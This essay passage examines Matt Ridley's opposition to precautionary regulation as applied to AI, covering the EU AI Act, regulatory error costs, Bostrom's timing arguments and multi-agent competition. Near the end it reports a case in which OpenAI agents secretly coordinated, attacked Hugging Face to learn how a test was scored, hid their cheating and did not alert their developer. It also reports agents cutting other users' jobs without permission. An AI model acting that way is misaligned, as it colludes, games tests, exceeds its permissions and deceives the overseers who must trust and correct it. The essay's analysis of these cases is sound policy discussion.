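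Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Another science writer, Bailey (2023), made the objection closest to Ridley's thinking in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason. He argued that people advance through trial and error, that AI would be no different, and that a pause wouldn't work anyway. He was right about at least the last point, since the laboratories carried on.

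In 2026 the leaders of some of those laboratories began asking for a slowdown. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that getting companies and countries to agree to a slowdown could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block dangerous training runs. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

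Ridley's general argument suggests he would oppose all three proposals. Each allows someone to stop an experiment before it has done any harm, and licences tend to favour companies that can afford lawyers, the kind of barrier he complained about in 2024. But this inference is weaker than it looks, because he has praised a licensing authority for embryo research and called for stricter control of virus research. He evidently accepts prior restraint where he thinks the danger is real, so his opposition would depend on his judgement that the danger from AI is remote.

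### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to its use. It bans a few practices, including social scoring. It classes AI as "high-risk" if it is used in safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, or for sensitive purposes such as hiring, marking exams, scoring credit and policing. Chatbots have to disclose that they are machines, and makers of image generators have to mark the output as artificial. The Act imposes few or no duties on most other software, such as spam filters and video games.

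Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must assess and reduce the risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The maker must then show, through a conformity assessment, that the system complies with the law. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Future of AI Will Not Be Invented in Europe* (2022) likens these assessments to "permission slips". But for most of the sensitive uses, the maker does the assessment itself and nobody else has to approve it. Outside assessors are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already required them, such as many medical devices.

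Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission but doesn't need its permission to train or release the model, so the Act doesn't include the kind of licensing that Altman proposed.

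The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. The Commission has been able to fine developers of those models since August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in the same month, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a wider simplification of digital law. TeachPrivacy quotes a New York Times report that attributed the change to growing concern that overregulation was holding back the economy.

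In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start of the duties to December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also added a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. As of December 2026, the part of the Act that critics attack most therefore does not yet bind anyone, and nobody can have measured its effects.

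### Is the Act precautionary in Ridley's sense?

Brussels Signal's *EU's vain desire to be AI regulatory boss* (2024) presents the AI Act as an example of the EU's commitment to the precautionary principle. This is largely right for high-risk systems. The maker must meet the burden of proof before the first sale, and gets no credit if the system replaces something worse. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications must document it and test it for bias, while a manager who sorts them by hand needs no assessment, however prejudiced he is. Discrimination law applies both to him and to a company that uses the software.

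In other respects the Act is milder than the rules Ridley usually attacks. The maker must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but needn't prove that no harm will occur. When deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider the likely benefits. The Act leaves most AI alone, so it combines weak precaution for AI in general with fairly strong precaution for the listed uses.

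Developers can release the most powerful models without a conformity assessment, while an exam-marking program needs one. Someone who fears advanced AI will think this is the wrong way round. Ridley might also find it odd, but he would presumably want to drop the requirement for the exam-marking program.

### When precaution and innovation conflict

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Lancaster University economist Kaivanto (2025) asks whether an AI regulator can follow both principles at once. Kaivanto starts from two mistakes a regulator can make: blocking a harmless innovation (a type I error, or false positive) and allowing a harmful one (a type II error), as governments did with asbestos.

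In their weak forms, Kaivanto argues, both principles tell the regulator to count the full cost of both errors, so they don't conflict. The right decision depends on a ratio:

(chance that the product is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance that it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

Kaivanto recommends that the regulator block the product if the ratio is low enough and allow it if the ratio is high enough, in either case without waiting for better evidence. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. Both thresholds depend on how well the available tests can tell harmful products from harmless ones.

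Suppose that one product in ten is harmful, that wrongly blocking a harmless one costs society 10, and that wrongly allowing a harmful one costs 90. The ratio is then (0.9 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 90), or 1, and the regulator should be guided by the test results. If allowing a harmful product costs 9,000 instead, the ratio falls to 0.01. Suppose also that harmless products score 0 on average in testing and harmful ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Under Kaivanto's formula, the regulator should then block anything that scores above about −4.1, which is practically everything, because the test is too weak to change the decision.

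With a better test, on which harmful products score 3 on average, the threshold rises to about zero. The regulator can then approve almost half of the harmless products and only about one in 800 of the harmful ones. If the worst outcomes are very bad, better testing is therefore the way to get a cautious regulator to approve more new products. Someone who shares Ridley's aims has reason to support the testing that the Act and Amodei's plan would require, if the tests are informative and cost less than the products are worth.

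The precautionary and innovation principles conflict in their strong forms, because a person who holds safety or innovation as an absolute value won't trade it against anything. Kaivanto's example of the strong innovation principle is a 2019 paper by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which says "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. He calls this the mirror image of the strongest form of precaution. By this test, Ridley asked for the weak form of the innovation principle in the Lords in 2017, but his column a few weeks later came closer to the strong form.

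Kaivanto also reports that the innovation principle guided the Commission throughout the development of the AI Act. One result is that each member state must set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox reduces the harm from a type II error by limiting how many people a failed trial can hurt, while companies and regulators learn from the trial. This is close to the room for trial and error that Ridley wants. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular applications of general-purpose models but not for the models themselves. A regulator supervising a trial of a medical chatbot in one hospital, for instance, learns little about how other people will use the underlying model.

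### Are the Act's duties proportionate?

Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the committee on which Ridley sat, takes a different view of regulation. In *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*, Clement-Jones (2025) calls himself an optimist about AI but says that it is "unlike anything we've seen before", partly because it may be more autonomous. A commentary in Fortune (2025) dismisses the claim that weakening the EU AI Act would promote innovation as a "red herring" from large technology companies, and argues that European start-ups suffer far more from the red tape that still divides the single market. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *The EU AI Act* adds that critics have blamed the Act for product launch delays caused by other EU laws, and that US companies face separate AI rules in almost 40 states.

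The case for checks before sale is strongest where the people harmed can't easily find out what happened to them. Trial and error works badly when the people running the trial don't notice the errors or suffer the consequences. A job applicant whom a program rejects unfairly may never learn that a program was involved. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. It was part of a system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal took years to come out.

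Critics reply that the list of high-risk uses covers far more than this. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's draft, who said in 2025 that "alarmism and time pressure" don't produce solid laws. The article warns that the Act and the GDPR will cause Europe to miss the AI transformation, and mentions self-driving cars that reduce the risk of accidents, deaths and injuries by 91 per cent. Such cars are a poor example, because the EU regulates them mainly through vehicle safety laws and the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to them directly.

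Grimm gives a better example in *Let Europeans use AI*. A maths teacher builds a tool that gives pupils a weekly quiz, then sets each of them homework at the right level. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes. Because the tool evaluates pupils and steers their learning, it will count as high-risk under the Act, and the teacher will have to work through the compliance rules before using it. The Act exempts some minor tools, but not those that profile people, as this one probably does.

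The example shows a weakness in regulating by category. The duties were tolerable when building such a system took a company several months, because compliance added only modestly to the work. Now that a teacher can build one in an afternoon, compliance is nearly all of the work, and he will probably give up and set the whole class the same homework. If the tool misjudged a pupil, she would get a week of homework that was too easy or too hard, and the teacher could correct it the following Monday.

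## Does the argument hold for advanced AI?

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. A government that approves a harmful pesticide can later ban it, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people learned how to handle risk from wars, epidemics and accidents, and that even the worst of these barely affected humanity's long-term fate. Habits that served people well against those smaller dangers may mislead them about a threat to the whole species, which allows no second attempt.

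An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cause 1 million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay saves lives on average if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points (1 million divided by 8 billion). Cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.98 per cent would be enough. Caution can therefore be the better choice even when regulators count the harm from waiting, as Ridley says they should.

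The dispute over delaying AI is about how large the risk of catastrophe is and whether delay would reduce it. If a year's delay would cause a million deaths, it isn't justified by a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, because eliminating that chance would save only 8,000 lives on average. Nor is it justified by a large chance of catastrophe that the delay wouldn't reduce.

### What waiting costs

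Bostrom has since made a better case for speed than Ridley has. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of the AI killing everyone by nearly 0.8 percentage points.

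Bostrom's own model counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would have 1,400, because everyone's yearly risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below about 97 per cent.

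That compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either, since the risk could fall as safety research advances, but in the model everyone has roughly a one-in-40 chance of dying during each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 18 per cent or less. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow.

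These results depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 97 per cent would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and he notes that counting future generations can in theory justify very long delays. He also does not recommend permissionless innovation. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, and somebody would need the power to enforce that pause.

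Delay could also increase other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. But it also leaves people exposed for longer to threats that a superintelligence could reduce, such as synthetic biology. He argues that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is the larger danger and raise it if the others are. Much therefore depends on how the danger from AI compares with that from engineered viruses. Ridley and Bill Gates had a brief exchange about both in 2010.

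### Objections put to Ridley himself

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, reviewed *The Rational Optimist* for the Wall Street Journal that November. He liked Ridley's history of trade and progress but asked what was wrong with "guarding against threats that might become real, large problems" (Gates 2010). He listed two that Ridley had passed over, large-scale bioterrorism and pandemics, and could foresee nothing else that might kill over a billion people. He wrote that "some would put super-intelligent computers on that list" but did not include them himself. He also complained that Ridley had dismissed pandemics because of one false alarm, the H1N1 flu of 2009.

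Ridley answered in the same newspaper. In *Matt Ridley on Where Progress Comes From* (2010), he acknowledged that Gates might be right to worry about computers and pandemics, but said he had "yet to be persuaded that either is more than a small risk". He summed up his attitude as "Don't despair, be ambitious" in *A debate in the Wall Street Journal*, on his website.

That doesn't answer Gates, because a small risk of an enormous disaster can be worth guarding against. A 1 per cent chance of a billion deaths amounts to 10 million deaths on average. Covid-19 arrived nine years later, and Ridley has admitted he was wrong about pandemics.

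Gates has been less consistent about AI. In January 2015 he said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" (*Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I*). By July 2023 he was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity (Fortune, 2023).

Gates had also asked the climate scientist Ken Caldeira to read part of the book. According to Gates's review, Caldeira noticed that Ridley celebrated America's cleaner air without crediting the government regulations that had cleaned it. Ridley made a similar omission five years later in his opening statement for *Munk Debate, Toronto*. He listed the fears of his youth, including acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, and said that every one had been a false alarm or greatly exaggerated. But the ozone layer is recovering because governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying it. Precaution will look unnecessary even when it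 works if people count the disasters it prevented as false alarms.

Ridley and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued for the motion that "humankind's best days lie ahead" (Munk Debates, *Progress Debate*, 2015), and the writers Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton argued against it. Gladwell objected that progress also creates greater and greater risks. *Believing in progress is not the same as believing in perfection* (2015), a blog post on the debate, calls this Gladwell's one good challenge but says Ridley and Pinker answered it.

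Ridley anticipated part of this objection. He asked whether he was like the man who falls off a skyscraper and shouts "so far so good" as he passes the second floor. He said no, because every generation thinks it stands at a turning point, and because his optimism came from understanding that life improves as people combine ideas into new ones. His first reason is a fair argument against believing any particular prophet of doom. The second is weaker, since people can also combine ideas into weapons. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because no one would be here to observe the alternative.

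In *The rational optimist*, a review for Chemistry World, Derry Jones remarked that a former chairman of Northern Rock should be wary of disasters. Ridley chaired the British bank when it suffered a run in 2007 and the government had to rescue it. The jibe is unfair as an argument about crops, but it illustrates the problem with AI. Northern Rock could fail without ruining its depositors because the government bailed it out.

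Other objections apply to technological optimism in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom suggests that there is a level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly gets devastated. His examples include home biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. If such a technology is possible, the harmlessness of earlier inventions gives little reassurance. Admirers of Ridley have used his attack on precaution to answer worries about AI, and critics reply that this answer works only if nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an AI catastrophe are all impossible. The critics overstate their case, because the answer would also work if the risk were small enough or if precaution did nothing to reduce it.

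### Why control virus research and not AI?

By the time of his Spectator article in November 2023, Ridley wanted governments to regulate the most dangerous virus research, partly because he thinks Covid probably started in a laboratory in Wuhan, where scientists were recombining the genes of bat viruses. Many virologists still favour a natural origin. Even if Covid began elsewhere, Ridley wrote, the possibility of a laboratory origin has shown hostile governments and criminals what a virus can do. He also cited a secret laboratory in Reedley, California, which a council officer discovered after noticing a garden hose. It held samples of several dangerous viruses, and no American agency was monitoring such laboratories. He added that only governments would fund the riskiest research, because "no venture capitalist would touch it".

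This is a precautionary argument, because Ridley asks for controls without waiting for certainty about where Covid came from, as the weak form of the principle recommends. He made another in early 2025, when he told the Rational Optimist Society's *Weekly Diary* that he opposed shading the Earth to cool it because there was "too much chance of unintended consequences when we know so little". An escaped virus or a dimmed sky could harm people everywhere before anyone could fix the problem, unlike a bad vacuum cleaner. Perhaps Ridley accepts precaution only for risks of that kind, though he has never stated this as a rule.

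Ridley evidently thinks advanced AI doesn't fall on the same side of the line. In the same conversation he said he "agreed with almost every word" of a speech in Paris by J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, who had said he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Ridley also called AI overrated for the next five years and underrated for the next fifteen. If he expects it to change the world that soon, by a "remote" risk he must mean an unlikely one rather than a distant one.

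His reasons for treating the two cases differently have not held up well. Private funding is no reassurance, because investors in an AI company can lose only their stake, no matter how many other people a disaster hurts. In the article he mocked virologists who might tell a dictator that "if we don't do this research our enemies will", but people make the same argument for racing China to build more powerful AI. The two dangers also overlap. In January 2026, Bill Gates warned that AI in the wrong hands could cause something like the Covid pandemic (Pringle 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*).

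Ridley's ranking has some academic support. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) treats everybody who is able to end civilisation as a source of risk, and a superintelligence as one more. If 3,000 molecular biologists could do it, adding a superintelligence a hundred times as dangerous as any of them is like adding another 100 biologists, which shortens civilisation's median survival time by about 3 per cent. But this calculation leaves out the help that AI could give the biologists. If it also doubled each one's chance of success, it would cut the survival time in half. And the paper ranks AI low only because it puts the biological danger so high, so it gives no reason to think AI is safe.

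### Many AIs instead of one

In 2026 Ridley argued that an AI takeover is unlikely, however capable the technology becomes, because different AIs will hold one another in check. The fullest account of this argument is second-hand. The publication Quantum Zeitgeist described his talk at the ARC conference in London, and the Rational Optimist Society, of which he is honorary founder, republished the description. He reportedly told the audience that people use the wrong pronoun for AI: "It's not it. It's them." He expects "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI". He compared them to viruses and great white sharks, which he said are already trying to kill us but don't win because each has to compete with everything else.

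Ridley is right that many stories of AI takeover assume a single system with no serious rival, and several companies already make models of similar ability. But ecosystems are less reassuring than he suggests. The brown tree snake reached Guam in the 1940s and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had no defence against it. Many large animals died out after humans, a much cleverer competitor, reached their continents. And competition between predators, such as foxes and stoats, doesn't protect the rabbits they both hunt.

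McBride, summarising Ridley's argument for a podcast, says that hostile agents such as coronaviruses fail "not because we defeat them" but because they compete for the same resources. Smallpox is a counterexample. It killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before governments and doctors eradicated it through a worldwide vaccination campaign.

AIs also differ from species in ways that weaken the analogy. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies tend to make the same mistakes. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. They could have completed eight jobs by splitting up. When they learned that one service was working again, all nine sometimes chose it and left the other idle.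 An AI that guards against copies of itself may overlook the same things they do.

AIs may also cooperate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's report for the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some agents reduced their own chances of success to help the group, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. One agent showed some restraint by vetoing another's plan to contact a real person, but the agents did not stop the attack.

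All the agents came from one company and had the same goal of passing a test, so they were more like an ant colony than a set of rival species. Agents from competing companies might have exposed one another. Their main aim also seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking power over people. In Lehmann's (2026) interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan is unconvinced by predictions of doom. Still, Ridley should have expected the agents to cooperate, because he argued in *The Origins of Virtue* (1996) that cooperation grows from the bottom up with nobody in charge. No person told the agents to organise, although one agent soon took charge and assigned work to many of the others.

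When agents serve different people, the usual problem is poor coordination. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software changes. With the shared budget, teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent. Agents from some other developers shut down or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, though Opus 5 never did.

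None of these failures was an attempted takeover, and agents that coordinate so badly may be bad at conspiring. But competition didn't produce a healthy balance either, and the agents did better when someone imposed rules. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. In the group orders, preventing agents from checking out before they had read their messages fixed 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed. Many agents can therefore do better than one, as Ridley would hope, if someone has designed good rules for them. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody can count on such rules in shared systems that arise on their own.

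### Defence by rival AIs

The best evidence for Ridley's idea, "Use an AI to catch an AI", comes from Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own". According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first tried leading models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious code. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

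This supports Ridley in two ways. The defenders benefited from having more than one kind of AI to choose from, and safeguards built into the leading models as a precaution against helping attackers also blocked the defenders.

He could add that trial and error still worked. The attack did limited damage, and OpenAI slowed its development of new models while it strengthened its safeguards. People can keep learning this way as long as dangerous AIs fail visibly and early enough to be stopped. That may not last. Axios reports that the agents put considerable effort into hiding their cheating.

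The defence also had limits. Hugging Face's AI helped to analyse a break-in that had already happened, and people decided what to do about it. METR's investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Identifying the culprit is useful after a break-in, but if an AI had helped somebody release an engineered virus, identifying that AI would not undo the release.

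Ridley expects competition between AIs to keep people safe. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, also hopes that AIs will provide safety, but his approach needs some of them to cooperate. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he no longer thinks the world will agree on how to use AI safely, and instead hopes that AIs with a shared idea of what is good will form coalitions to defend people against the others. But AIs that can cooperate to protect people can also cooperate against them, so the outcome depends on the AIs' goals as well as their number.

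Dalrymple now puts the chance of doom at 5 per cent. If doom means everyone dies, and a year's delay leads to 1 million deaths, the delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it removed more than one four-hundredth of the risk. If the delay leads to 62 million deaths, as Bostrom's figure implies, it would have to remove about a sixth of the risk.
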